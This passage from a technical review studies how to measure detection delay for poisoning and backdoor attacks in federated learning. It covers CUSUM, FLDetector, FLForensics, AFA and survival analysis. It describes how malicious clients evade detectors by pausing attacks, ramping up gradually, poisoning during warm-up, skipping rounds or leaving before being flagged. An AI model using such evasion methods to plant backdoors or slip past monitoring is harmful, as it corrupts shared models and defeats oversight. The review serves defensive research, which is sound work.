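Bayraktar and Lai (2013), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, analysed the equivalent problem for sensors. Several sensors watch the same environment and report to a control centre, which adds up their evidence in one CUSUM. In their attack, one dishonest sensor always reports a signal as strong as a real change would produce in all the sensors together. The total then climbs steadily even when nothing has changed, so false alarms come quickly.

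The control centre can raise the threshold to restore the ARL, but this no longer works well. Normally a slightly higher threshold makes false alarms much rarer, because an honest total only reaches it by chance. Under this attack the total climbs steadily both before and after the change, so raising the threshold delays real alarms almost as much as false ones. Bayraktar and Lai proved that the delay then grows in proportion to the ARL rather than to its logarithm.

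Their formulas give a delay of about 3 time steps for five sensors, a shift of 1 and an ARL of 1,000, if all the sensors are honest. If the control centre wants the same ARL despite one dishonest sensor, the delay is at least 385 time steps.

Their simplest remedy is to run a separate CUSUM for each sensor, ignore the first alarm and act on the second. A dishonest sensor can raise only one alarm, so a false alarm still requires a mistake by an honest sensor. If the dishonest sensor stays silent to delay detection, two honest sensors can still raise the alarm. In the example, the delay is then at most about 26 time steps, much longer than 3, because each sensor has to collect enough evidence on its own.

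Bayraktar and Lai recover some of that speed by dividing the sensors into three groups, combining the evidence within each group and waiting for alarms from two groups. The dishonest sensor can corrupt only one group, and the other two detect the change faster than single sensors would.

Fellouris and colleagues extended the analysis to several dishonest sensors. If at most M of the K sensors are dishonest, the control centre can wait for M + 1 separate alarms. It can also use a form of voting, which requires several sensors' totals to be above the threshold at the same moment. A third rule, Low-Sum-CUSUM, discards the M highest totals and adds up the rest. This leaves dishonest sensors that exaggerate with little influence, while those that stay silent only withhold their own evidence.

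Suppose four of 20 sensors are dishonest and the other 16 all observe the change. When false alarms are very rare, Low-Sum-CUSUM is about 12 times as fast as waiting for five alarms, because it combines evidence from many sensors. This advantage disappears when honest sensors are barely a majority. With nine sensors, four of them dishonest, waiting for five alarms is always the best of the three rules.

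All three rules need more than M honest sensors to observe the change. In federated learning, enough honest clients could notice an attack that lowers the model's accuracy on their own data. They would usually not notice a backdoor, because the model would behave normally on their data, which contain no trigger. To detect backdoors, the server therefore has to examine the updates itself.

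## How is delay measured when the attack's first round is unknown?

The delay τ − ν depends on the onset ν, which the server never observes. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the onset, withholds it from the detector, and can subtract it from the alarm round. In a live system, only the attacker knows when the poisoning began, so the operator has to estimate the onset after the alarm.

Even in a simulation, the same detector can look fast or slow depending on the round chosen as the attack's onset. Tests of FLDetector show how large the difference can be.

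### How FLDetector works

FLDetector relies on honest clients' updates being fairly predictable from one round to the next. In each round, the server takes four steps:

1. It predicts each client's update as: previous update + H · (new model − old model). H estimates how updates change when the model changes. The server calculates a single H for all clients from the last ten rounds.
2. It measures the distance between each prediction and the update it receives, then divides by the total distance for all clients in that round.
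3. It averages each client's results over the last ten rounds. This average is the client's suspicion score.
4. It checks whether the scores form more than one group, by comparing how tightly they cluster with how tightly random scores would. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups and flags everyone in the group with the higher average.

Suppose 28 of 100 clients are malicious, and their updates are three times as far from the prediction as honest ones. Before the attack, each client accounts for about 0.010 of the total distance. During the attack, each attacker accounts for 0.019 and each honest client for 0.006. Each client's score is its average share over a ten-round window. After five rounds of attack, half the window still predates the attack, so the scores are only 0.015 and 0.008. The gap keeps widening until the tenth round, so the length of the window largely determines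 how quickly the server can react.

### One detector, two delays

*FLDetector* reports that the first few dozen rounds could be unstable, so in its experiments the server started checking clients in round 50. By default, the malicious clients attacked from the first round, so the earliest possible alarm came 49 rounds after the onset, or 50 by Lorden's count. By then, 28 attackers had sent 1,372 poisoned updates.

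In a separate test on MNIST, the attackers started in round 50 and alternated between 50 rounds of poisoning and 50 rounds of honest training. The server detected them at about round 60, a delay of roughly 10 rounds, which matches the window length.

The 49-round delay comes almost entirely from the server waiting until round 50 to start checking, and the 10-round delay from the scoring method. When the attack starts in round 1, the window is already full of poisoned rounds by then, so the server could raise the alarm as soon as it starts checking. Reporting only the second test makes the detector look about five times as fast as reporting only the first.

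The shorter delay is not always the cheaper one, because the server restarts training after an alarm and a late restart repeats more rounds.

The wait could probably be shorter. In tests on CIFAR-10 with starting rounds from 10 to 60, earlier starts lowered detection accuracy only slightly, and the server still removed most of the attackers. However, the tests used only one backdoor attack, which enlarges the malicious updates and is relatively easy to spot.

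### Does FLDetector name the right clients?

A delay of 10 rounds means little if the server flags the wrong clients. In the original 2022 results on FEMNIST, the server missed no attackers and flagged 0% to 20% of honest clients. Two years later, *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* reported much worse results. The table compares the server's detection accuracy (the share of clients it classified correctly) when it used plain averaging. The second attack, A Little Is Enough, keeps malicious updates within the normal range of honest ones.

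| Dataset and attack | 2022 tests | 2024 tests |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, scaling attack | 81% | 96% |
| MNIST, A Little Is Enough | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling attack | 88% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10, A Little Is Enough | 80% | 0% |

An accuracy of 0% means the server flagged every honest client and no attackers, so it separated the two groups perfectly but swapped their labels. This probably happened because the crafted updates were more predictable than the honest ones, which gave the honest clients higher scores. If any alarm counted as detection, this result could still produce a short delay. A delay should therefore count only if the server flags a malicious client.

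The 2024 paper attributes this to differences between clients' data. That cannot be the whole explanation, because both sets of tests used the same method and default setting to make clients' data differ. However, in the scaling attacks, the attackers multiplied their updates by 100 in the 2022 tests but did not enlarge them in the 2024 tests, which makes the 2024 updates harder to spot. The 2024 paper also argues that FLDetector cannot detect clients that poison their data but then train as instructed, because their updates are as consistent as those of honest clients.

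### What if the attack starts during the warm-up?

FLDetector's server only waits during its 50-round warm-up, which delays the alarm for an attack in this period but does not prevent it. The risk is greater for detectors such as FedRR that use the warm-up to learn what is normal.

Suppose a detector learns each client's average score during the warm-up and then looks for a rise of 1. An attacker that poisons half of the warm-up rounds raises its learned average by 0.5, so its score later appears to rise by only 0.5. With an ARL of 1,000, the simple delay formula then gives a delay of at least 55 rounds instead of 14. An attacker that poisons every warm-up round shows no rise, so the detector can catch it only by chance.

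A short warm-up limits this risk but gives the detector less to learn from. Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq (2021), in *On the Initial Behavior Monitoring Issues in Federated Learning*, tested how long a server should wait. They used ten clients and a defence that removes clients whose models stop improving on the server's own test data. Some attackers poisoned every round, some began after a period of honest training, and some switched at random between honest and malicious behaviour. The table shows the model's accuracy on MNIST in round 58.

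| Attack | No defence | Defence from round 0 | From round 10 | From round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| After an honest start | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| At random | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

Waiting ten rounds gave the best accuracy against all three attacks. Against the constant attack, starting immediately was worse than having no defence. The researchers attribute the poor early results to wrong decisions about clients. On CIFAR-10, waiting ten rounds was better than starting immediately against two of the attacks and made no difference against the third.

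This is weak evidence for a ten-round warm-up in general. Every client had a copy of the same training data, so honest clients differed much less than they would in practice. The attackers also sent random numbers with a very large spread. These would normally ruin a plain average at once, so it is surprising that the undefended model still reached 75%. Al Mallah and colleagues did not report detection delays either.

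In other defences, the length of the warm-up depends on how many clients the server has seen. In *FedLNS* (2026), a defence for jointly training language models, the detector starts once its memory covers a chosen share of the clients. This took about 3 rounds for 25% of them, 7 for 50% and 13 to 14 for 75%, which is consistent with the server picking a random tenth of the clients each round. Because the starting round can vary from run to run, researchers should report it for each run.

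When an attack begins before the detector starts, the simplest solution is to report two delays, one from the attack's onset and one from the start of monitoring. If the attack starts in round 1, the detector starts in round 50 and the alarm comes in round 60, the delays are 59 and 10 rounds. An operator needs the first delay to judge the harm, while a researcher comparing detection methods may also want the second.

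### Attacks that stop and resume

An attacker can avoid detection by behaving honestly most of the time. In FLDetector's periodic test, the attackers' suspicion scores dropped to about the same level as honest clients' whenever the attack paused. Shorter bursts would be harder to detect. In the earlier example, if the 28 attackers poisoned three rounds in every ten, the window would always contain three poisoned rounds, and the gap between their scores and honest clients' scores would be only 30% as large.

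An attacker may lose very little by pausing. The 2024 tracing paper tested this with 20 malicious clients out of 100 on CIFAR-10. When the malicious clients planted a backdoor in every round, the attack success rate was 68%. When they attacked in one round out of five, it was 73%, and it fell to 12% only when they attacked in one round out of ten. When they attacked at random, with a 20% chance in each round, the success rate was 20%. This may be lower than for the one-in-five schedule because the regular schedule let all 20 attack in the same rounds.

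Pauses in an attack make the delay hard to interpret. Suppose a client poisons rounds 20 to 24, trains honestly until round 69, resumes poisoning in round 70 and is flagged in round 73. The delay is 53 rounds by the usual definition, but only 3 rounds from the start of the second burst. The client sent nine poisoned updates, including the one in the alarm round. The researcher should report the 53 rounds, because the malicious client was in the pool throughout, and also the nine updates, as a measure of the harm. An alarm in round 40 would also count as a detection, even though the client was behaving honestly at the time.

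If the server only reduces a client's weight temporarily, an attacker can return to full weight repeatedly. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* describes a defence in which the server sets a counter to a fixed number M when it flags a client. The counter drops by one in every round without a new flag, and the client has a lower weight until the counter reaches zero. With M = 5, a client that isn't flagged again returns to full weight in the fifth round after the flag. In a test with five clients over 20 rounds, this defence raised final accuracy from 41% to 84%, but the paper gives no detection delay. For such a defence, researchers should measure a separate delay for each burst of attacks.

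### Attacks that grow gradually

Some attacks start with a poisoned update too weak for anyone to notice. Suppose a client's average score starts to rise in round 100 and grows by 0.01 per round, so that the shift reaches 0.5 in round 149 and 1 in round 199. A CUSUM built for a shift of 1 subtracts 0.5 from every score, so its total starts to climb steadily only after round 149. Without chance variation, the total would reach a threshold of 6.9 in round 186.

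The delay is 86 rounds from the first poisoned update and 37 from the round in which the shift reached 0.5. Measured from the round in which the attack reached full strength, it is −13, which makes it look as if detection came before the attack. Of these starting points, only the first poisoned update doesn't depend on an arbitrary level.

However, the 86-round delay overstates the harm, because the early updates were weak. If harm is proportional to the shift, the client does about 38 units of harm before the alarm, compared with 86 if it had attacked at full strength throughout. For gradual attacks, researchers should report both the delay and the exposure weighted by the strength of each update.

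### Which onset should a simulation use?

The onset that causes the longest delay depends on the detector. A CUSUM is slowest when the attack begins with the first monitored round, but a detector that builds up trust in clients can be slowest when the attack begins late. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) describes a system in which each client starts with a reputation of 0.5. In each round, the server mixes the old reputation with a new mark between 0 and 1, initially giving 95% of the weight to the old one. In the paper's main backdoor tests, the attackers were active only in rounds 60 to 80.

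If a client earns full marks for 59 rounds, its reputation rises to about 0.98. If it then starts poisoning and scores zero every round, its reputation takes 14 rounds to fall below 0.5, whereas a client that attacks from round 1 falls below 0.5 immediately. The system gives less weight to the past as training continues, which shortens this delay, and its filter can still reject poisoned updates in the meantime.

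Researchers can avoid relying on one onset by reporting Lorden's or Pollak's worst-case delay. They can also follow Shiryaev by drawing the onset at random and averaging the delay over the draws.

The following example applies these approaches to a detector like FLDetector. The detector starts checking in round 50 and needs ten poisoned rounds in its window before it can raise the alarm. An attack that starts in round 1 therefore has a delay of 49 rounds, and one that starts in round 40 or later has a delay of 10. For simplicity, the detector never raises a false alarm.

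| Choice of onset | Delay |
|---|---|
| Always round 1 | 49 rounds |
| Always round 50 | 10 rounds |
| Random, rounds 1 to 100 | 17.8 rounds on average |
| Random, rounds 1 to 1,000 | 10.8 rounds on average |
| Worst case | 49 rounds |

The average delay depends on the range of onsets. When the range is long, the few early attacks that the detector handles badly barely affect the average. A random onset is reasonable if the attacker knows nothing about the detector, but if the attacker can choose when to start, the worst-case delay is the relevant figure.

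Lorden's and Pollak's figures are the same here because the example has no random variation, but they can differ in a real system. Suppose an honest client's prediction error averages 1, an attacker's averages 3, and the server raises the alarm when the average over the last ten rounds reaches 2. Detection takes five poisoned rounds after a typical history, but six if the client's errors happened to average 0.5 before the attack. Pollak's definition averages the delay over such histories, while Lorden's uses the worst one, which a researcher usually has to find by analysis because random simulations rarely produce it.

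Pollak's figure is easier to simulate but can require many runs, because the researcher has to discard every run with a false alarm before the attack starts. With an ARL of 30, as in the FedRR tests, only about 4% of runs would reach round 100 without a false alarm, so 1,000 simulations would leave about 36 usable runs. Xie and colleagues avoided this by starting the attack in the first monitored round.

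It is most informative to plot the average delay against the attack's first round, including rounds before the detector starts, and to state the worst value. Readers can then work out the average for whichever first rounds they consider likely.

### How can an operator estimate the onset after an alarm?

After an alarm in a live system, the operator can estimate the attack's first round from the stored record. For a CUSUM, a natural estimate is the round after the total was last at zero. In the seven-round example from the previous section, the total was zero in round 3 and climbed to 2.5 by round 7. If the alarm came in round 7, the estimate would be round 4, which is correct.

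A single estimate of the attack's first round can look more precise than it is, so an operator also needs a range. Saha and Ramdas (2025) show how to calculate one in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*. Their method tests whether the attack could have started at each round up to the alarm, and the rounds that pass form the range. A round is too late if the rounds just before it look like an attack, and too early if the rounds just after it look honest.

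In the example, the evidence is strongest against an attack that began in round 7. Rounds 4 to 6 would then have been honest, but their scores are about 7.4 times as likely under an attack. A standard statistical bound requires a ratio of about 40 to rule out a round with 95% confidence, so the operator cannot rule out any of the seven rounds, even though the estimate of the first round was exactly right.

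The range of plausible onset rounds narrows, relative to the length of the record, as the attack gets stronger. A shift of 1 gives 0.5 units of evidence per round, so it takes about seven rounds to build up a ratio of 40, and the operator can typically locate the onset to within about seven rounds on either side. For a shift of 0.5, the figure is about 30 rounds.

The guarantee holds only if the alarm was not false. After a false alarm, the attack has not begun and may never begin, so no range of past rounds can contain its first round. Saha and Ramdas prove that this condition is unavoidable for any detector with a finite ARL, such as a CUSUM. They can remove it only for detectors that limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

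The method must also allow for the chance that a false alarm would have stopped the detector earlier. With an ARL of 1,000, an honest client has about a 41% chance of reaching round 900 without a false alarm. To keep 95% confidence, the method must therefore test round 900 at a 2% error level instead of 5%, which widens the range.

Saha and Ramdas's method works with any detector, even one whose inner workings are unknown, but its users must know or assume how the data behave before the change. This is difficult in federated learning because honest updates change as the model trains. FedRR's ranked scores might be suitable, since their distribution is known when honest clients have similar data.

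### How accurate are the estimates?

*Sharp Gaussian approximations for Decentralized Federated Learning* tests an onset estimate in a simulation where the true onset is step 250 of 500. When the test raises the alarm, the estimated onset is the earlier step whose average model has the largest weighted difference from the current average.

The table shows averages over the runs that raised an alarm, out of 500 runs for each attack strength. The last two columns give the delay as the operator would estimate it and the delay from the true onset.

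| Shift | Runs with an alarm | Estimated onset | Alarm | Estimated delay | True delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 201 | 401 | 199 | 151 |
| 1 | 97% | 265 | 412 | 147 | 162 |
| 2 | 100% | 250 | 356 | 107 | 106 |
| 3 | 100% | 250 | 335 | 85 | 85 |

These delays, including the 162 and 85 mentioned earlier, are measured in steps of local training. The clients share their models only every 20 steps, so a delay of 162 steps covers about eight exchanges. The test also uses the average of the clients' models at every step, which a server would not normally see between exchanges.

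For strong attacks, the estimates are accurate on average, but individual runs can be far off. At a shift of 3, the published 95% interval for the estimated onset runs from step 94 to step 276. An operator has only one run and could easily place the onset 150 steps before the attack began. If the operator uses the estimate to choose a clean model to restore, placing the onset too early only wastes work, but placing it too late leaves poison in the model.

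The weakest attack seems to cause an earlier alarm than the attack with a shift of 1, at step 401 instead of 412. This is misleading for two reasons:

- **Missed attacks.** The test raised no alarm in 83% of the runs at a shift of 0.5, and the average leaves these runs out. They are the runs in which detection would have taken longest.
- **False alarms.** The interval for the alarm starts at step 141, so some alarms came before the attack. When nobody was attacking, the test still raised an alarm in 4.6% of runs. At a shift of 1, false alarms are a small part of the total, but at 0.5 they could be a substantial part of the 86 alarms.

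If ten of the 86 alarms were false and came at step 180 on average, the other 76 would average step 430, a delay of 180 steps. Counting each missed attack as a delay of 250 steps, the longest the run allows, also restores the expected order, with an average delay of about 233 steps at a shift of 0.5 and 165 at a shift of 1.

Another experiment tested the method on MNIST, with five clients training a simple classifier for 200 steps. Three of them began swapping labels at step 50. The test detected the attack in 90% of runs, with an average alarm at step 96 and an average estimated onset at step 58. Estimating the onset too late makes the detector look faster than it is. Here, an operator would have estimated a delay of 37 steps when the true delay was 46.

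### Tracing attackers after deployment

If the detector never raises an alarm, the attack may come to light only when someone notices the finished model giving a wrong answer. The 2024 tracing paper introduces FLForensics, a method for finding the malicious clients at that point. During training, the server saves the global model and the clients' updates at regular intervals, every ten rounds by default. After someone reports a suspicious wrong answer, the server calculates how much each client contributed to it:

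influence = − Σ (learning rate × gradient · update)

The sum covers the saved rounds in which the client took part. The gradient shows how the model would have to change to make the wrong answer less likely, so a client that pushed the model towards that answer gets a high score.

Some honest clients also get high scores because their data contain many examples of the label the attacker chose. The server therefore calculates a second score using a random input with the same label. These honest clients score high on both inputs, while attackers score high mainly on the input the model got wrong. The server groups the clients by their two scores and flags the groups that match the attackers' pattern.

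In tests on five datasets with three attacks, FLForensics classified 95% to 100% of clients correctly. It needed about 15 GB of storage for 150 saved rounds with 100 clients on CIFAR-10. It did less well against weak attacks, missing 35% of malicious clients when they poisoned each round with a probability of 20%.

If the server catches a client only in this way, the delay includes the rest of training and the time until someone reports the wrong answer, so days are a better unit than rounds. The exposure is every poisoned update that the server let through. The saved rounds might also help to estimate when the attack began, because each one adds a separate term to the client's influence score. An operator could look for the point at which a client's terms become consistently high, which would date the start only to within ten rounds. The researchers did not test this method.

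## How do client sampling, dropout and missed clients distort the measured delay?

Even when the researcher knows when the attack began, the measured delay depends on how often the server samples the attackers and how the researcher counts attackers the detector never catches. Sampling makes a detector look slower when delay is measured in rounds, and leaving out the missed attackers makes it look faster.

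### How sampling stretches the delay

In the earlier example from *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, five of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 20 per round. The chance that a round includes at least one attacker is

1 − C(95, 20) / C(100, 20) = 68%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients from n. A particular attacker has only a 20% chance of taking part, and the last of the five takes part for the first time in about round 11 on average. Suppose a perfect detector flags each attacker at its first poisoned update. Every individual delay is then zero, yet about nine rounds still pass between the first poisoned update and the last detection. Those nine rounds come entirely from the sampling.

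Sampling also leaves some detectors without the history they rely on. FLANDERS predicts each client's model from the models of the previous round. If a client did not take part in that round, the server falls back on measuring the distance between its model and the global model. With 20 of 100 clients sampled per round, only about four of the 20 will have taken part in the previous round, so the server uses the fallback for the other 16. In a system with thousands or millions of clients, it would use the fallback for nearly every client, and FLANDERS becomes a heuristic similar to Krum, as the paper notes. In the paper's main tests, the server picked all 100 clients in every round.

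### How often must the server see a client?

Behfar and Mortier proved a theorem about detectors that need several observations of each client. Suppose a client takes part in each round with probability q, independently, and the detector needs at least m observations within a window of T rounds. The chance that it gets too few is

P(fewer than m) = Σ C(T, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(T − k), summed over k from 0 to m − 1

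They also give a simpler lower bound on this chance, 1 − qT/m. The table shows the chance and the bound for a detector that needs five observations of clients that take part in 10% of rounds.

| Rounds | Clients seen fewer than five times | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8% | 80% |
| 20 | 96% | 60% |
| 50 | 43% | 0% |
| 100 | 2% | none |

The server needs 50 rounds on average to observe a client five times, but after 50 rounds it has still seen 43% of clients fewer than five times. That share takes 89 rounds to fall below 5%. The simple lower bound on the share is useful only for short windows, because it reaches zero at 50 rounds.

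These waits start at an arbitrary moment, such as the round in which an attacker takes over the client. Time-to-detection starts with the first poisoned update, which counts as one observation, so the other four observations take 40 rounds on average.

The theorem's second part gives the number of observations a detector needs:

m ≥ (z₁ + z₂)² · σ² / b²

Here b is the shift that poisoning causes in a client's score, and σ is the standard deviation of the score. The constant z₁ depends on the acceptable false positive rate, and z₂ on the desired chance of catching an attacker. For a 5% false positive rate and an 80% chance of detection, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. A shift of one standard deviation then requires 8 observations, and a shift of half a standard deviation requires 32. At 10% participation, that means about 80 and 320 rounds. The phones in Google's Japanese keyboard run contributed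 about 2.3 times each in 3,000 rounds, fewer than either shift requires.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the server knows which direction the attack pushes the model in, and because it accepts a 5% false positive rate, which would flag 50 of 1,000 honest clients in every window. It is pessimistic in giving the detector a fixed window, since a detector that keeps its evidence for the whole run may eventually collect enough. The theorem therefore shows that detectors based on each client's history are slow when clients rarely take part, and fail if the run ends too soon. Behfar and Mortier's experiments lasted 20 rounds, so at 20% availability a detector needing five observations would have had too few to judge 63% of the clients.

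An attacker can delay detection by ignoring some of the server's requests. Suppose the server picks a client in 20% of rounds and discards observations older than 50 rounds. If the client always responds, there is a 2% chance that the server has fewer than five observations of it at the end of a 50-round window. If the client answers only half of the requests, the chance is 43%. It then sends half as many poisoned updates, but the server may take much longer to collect enough observations to judge it.

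### Converting participations into rounds

Operators usually state the limit on false alarms in rounds, and have to convert it into participations before setting the threshold. Suppose a CUSUM updates a client's total only when the client takes part, and the operator wants an ARL of 1,000 rounds. At 10% participation, a client takes part only about 100 times in 1,000 rounds, so the threshold can be lower. By the simple formula, the detector needs log(100)/0.5, or about 9 participations, to detect a shift of 1, compared with 14 using a threshold meant for full participation. The lower threshold shortens the delay from the first poisoned update from about 128 rounds to 82.

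Two attackers with the same exposure can also do different amounts of damage. In the earlier model with ten equally weighted updates per round, suppose a client sends five poisoned updates before its removal. If honest training corrects 10% of the error each round, five updates in consecutive rounds leave an error of 0.41, while five updates spaced ten rounds apart leave 0.15, because honest training has time to repair the model in between. If it corrects only 1% per round, as it might for a backdoor, the errors are 0.49 and 0.41. A long delay caused by sampling therefore does less harm than the same delay at full participation, but for a durable backdoor the number of updates matters much more than their spacing. When there are many attackers, spacing hardly helps, because others send poisoned updates in between.

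### Late and lost updates

A client that the server picks may never deliver its update. Suppose an attacker sends its first poisoned update in round 20, but the connection fails. Its next one arrives in round 27, and the detector flags the client in round 33. The delay is 13 rounds from the first update sent and 6 from the first received. The 6-round figure is a fairer measure of the detector, because nothing reached the server in round 20. Exposure should also include only updates that arrived. A simulation should record both the first send and the first arrival, since the researcher cannot reconstruct the difference afterwards.

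If the server accepts late updates, a client may send an update in round 30 that it computed from the model of round 25. A detector such as FLDetector, which predicts a client's update from the latest change in the model, would compare the late update with the wrong prediction, so an honest client with a slow connection could look suspicious. A poisoned update could also arrive after the server has flagged its sender, and it would add to the exposure unless the server checks the sender again before averaging.

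*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, describes attackers who deliberately withdraw clients at critical stages of training or cause delays. It recommends tracking dropout over time to see whether particular clients disappear at such moments. This is difficult when the clients are phones, because at least 5% of each round's sample normally drops out anyway. If the missing clients hold unusual data, their absence can also skew the model, so removing every client that often drops out would partly help the attacker.

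### What about attackers the detector never catches?

Suppose ten attackers start poisoning in round 0 and the run ends in round 100. The detector catches four of them, after 5, 8, 12 and 20 rounds. Three others leave after 10, 15 and 30 rounds without being caught, and the last three are still poisoning the model when the run ends.

The detector caught four of the ten attackers, after an average delay of 11.25 rounds. That average excludes the six it missed. The same omission made the weakest attack look faster to detect than a stronger one in the 2025 simulation described in the previous section.

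Medical researchers have the same problem when they measure how long patients survive. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I* that some patients have usually not had the event of interest when a study ends, so their true time to the event is unknown. These times are called censored. In a 100-round run, an attacker who leaves undetected after 10 rounds has a detection time of more than 10 rounds. One who attacks from the start and is never caught has a time of more than 100 rounds, and one who starts in round 80 and is never caught is censored after 20.

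The standard tool for such data is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Kaplan and Meier wrote of "death", but, as *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* notes, the word can stand for any event. Here the event is detection, and "survival" means going undetected. The estimate is

S(t) = Π (1 − d_j / r_j)

The product runs over every round up to t in which the detector catches at least one attacker. In such a round, d_j is the number of attackers caught and r_j is the number still at risk, meaning those present and not yet caught just before the round's detections. The next r_j equals the current one minus the attackers caught and those who left in between, as *Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay* explains. The table applies this to the ten attackers.

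| Round | Event | At risk | Factor | Estimated share undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Caught | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 8 | Caught | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 10 | Left | 8 | none | 80% |
| 12 | Caught | 7 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 15 | Left | 6 | none | 69% |
| 20 | Caught | 5 | 4/5 | 55% |
| 30 | Left | 4 | none | 55% |
| 100 | Run ends | 3 | none | 55% |

An attacker who leaves does not lower the curve, but every later detection lowers it by more because fewer attackers remain. The estimated share of attackers still undetected at round 100 is 55%. Dropping the three leavers from the data would give 43% (three of the remaining seven), and counting them as undetected until the end would give 60%.

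The median delay can't be estimated here because the curve never falls to 50%, so a researcher should report that the median is longer than 100 rounds. The curve is also very uncertain because there are only ten attackers. The standard error at round 100 is about 17 percentage points, so the true share of attackers still undetected could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to nine tenths.

### An average that includes the missed attackers

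An ordinary mean delay needs the detection time of every attacker. *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting* explains that this mean can be estimated from the data alone only if the survival curve reaches zero during the observation period. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, propose an average that stops at a chosen time and equals the area under the survival curve up to that point.

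For the ten attackers, the area up to round 100 is

5 × 1 + 3 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.686 + 80 × 0.549 = 60.3 rounds

If nobody left, an attacker would therefore go undetected for an average of about 60 of the first 100 rounds, more than five times the 11.25 rounds for the attackers the detector caught. Another detector with a restricted mean of 50 over the same 100 rounds would reduce undetected poisoning by about ten rounds per attacker on average.

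The restricted mean depends heavily on the cut-off. With a cut-off at round 30, it is 21.9 rounds. Researchers therefore have to use the same cut-off for every detector they compare, and it cannot be later than the longest observation. The planned end of training is a natural choice because it covers the whole period in which an attacker can poison the model.

The four attackers that the detector caught were present for 45 rounds in total, the leavers for 55 and the last three for 300, which makes 400 rounds, or 40 per attacker. This average describes the harm in this run. The restricted mean of 60 rounds describes the detector, and it is higher because it estimates what would have happened if the leavers had stayed.

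### When attackers leave because they attacked

Kaplan–Meier assumes that clients who leave would have had the same future chance of detection as those who stay. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* explains that, in medicine, the estimate can be biased if patients who drop out have a different risk from those who stay. The assumption holds for a phone that goes offline because its battery is flat, but probably not for an attacker who chooses when to leave.

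Attackers who leave before they are detected can bias the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the undetected share in either direction. An attacker who can estimate its own suspicion score may leave just before the server would have flagged it. Those who leave would then have been easier to catch than the others, and the estimate is too high. Attackers may also leave because they are skilled, planted a backdoor quickly and had no reason to stay. They may have been harder to catch, in which case the estimate is too low.

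The researcher can calculate limits without knowing why the three attackers left. If the detector would have caught all three as soon as they left, 30% of the attackers would be undetected at round 100 and the restricted mean would be 40 rounds. If it would never have caught them, the figures would be 60% and 64.5 rounds. The Kaplan–Meier results of 55% and 60.3 rounds are close to the pessimistic limits because three attackers stayed undetected for a long time.

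For an operator, an attacker who leaves after planting a working backdoor in the model has succeeded, so the departure is not missing data. The clearest summary of this run is that the detector caught 40% of the attackers, 30% escaped and 30% were still active at the end. In a simulation, the researcher can also repeat the run with the same attackers but no departures, so the assumption is not needed.

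### AFA: one table with both numbers

Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, published both the share of attackers their defence blocked and the average time it took. The defence, AFA, combines a per-round filter with a client detector. It works in three steps:

1. The server averages the clients' models, weighting each by its amount of data and by the client's record. It measures how similar each model is to the average, then discards models whose similarity is more than two standard deviations from the median on the side where the outliers appear to be. It repeats this with a wider limit until it finds no more outliers.
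2. It updates each client's record. The record is a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, here the probability that the client sends a good update. Every client starts with Beta(3, 3), which is centred on 50%. Each good update adds one to the first number and each bad update adds one to the second.
3. It blocks the client permanently if it is more than 95% certain that this probability is below 50%.

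After one bad update, a new client's record is Beta(3, 4). Its expected probability of a good update is 3/7, or 43%, so the server gives its next update less weight even if the filter accepts it. The probability that the true figure is below half is only 66%, so the server does not yet block the client.

In the tests, 30% of the clients were bad, and the server picked every client in every round. The bad clients added large random numbers to their models, labelled all their training examples with the same class, or trained on noisy inputs. The table shows the share of bad clients that AFA blocked and, in brackets, the average number of rounds it took to block them. Spambase is a set of emails labelled as spam or not spam.

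| Dataset | Clients | Random model changes | Flipped labels | Noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 100% (5.0) | 100% (13.7) | 100% (5.0) |
| MNIST | 100 | 100% (5.0) | 100% (5.0) | 100% (9.2) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 100% (5.0) | 100% (6.6) | 100% (5.0) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 100% (5.0) | 100% (5.0) | 100% (7.6) |
| Spambase | 10 | 100% (5.0) | 100% (5.1) | 100% (7.4) |
| Spambase | 100 | 100% (5.2) | 100% (5.8) | 100% (5.6) |
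| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 100% (5.0) | 90% (8.0) | 20% (32.7) |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 100% (5.0) | 100% (13.1) | 2.7% (84.1) |

Average detection times are misleading when a defence misses some malicious clients. With ten clients, AFA took an average of 8.0 rounds to catch label flippers on CIFAR-10 and 13.7 on MNIST, but the CIFAR-10 average leaves out the tenth of them that it missed. The runs apparently lasted 100 rounds, because the paper calculates that blocking 30% of the clients after five rounds saves 28.5% of the communication. If each missed client counts as 100 rounds, the restricted mean on CIFAR-10 is 0.9 × 8.0 + 0.1 × 100, or 17.2 rounds, so by this measure AFA was slower on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

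In the last and most extreme entry, 2.7% is about eight of the 300 bad clients (30 in each of ten runs). The 84.1-round figure is for those eight alone, and the restricted mean for all 300 is 99.6 rounds.

However, missing the noisy clients did almost no harm. With plain averaging and 100 clients, the model's error on CIFAR-10 was 35.9% with noisy clients and 35.8% without them, while label flipping raised it to 80.2%. Because some missed clients barely affect the model, researchers should report the damage from missed clients as well as how many were missed.

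### Does AFA need five bad updates or six?

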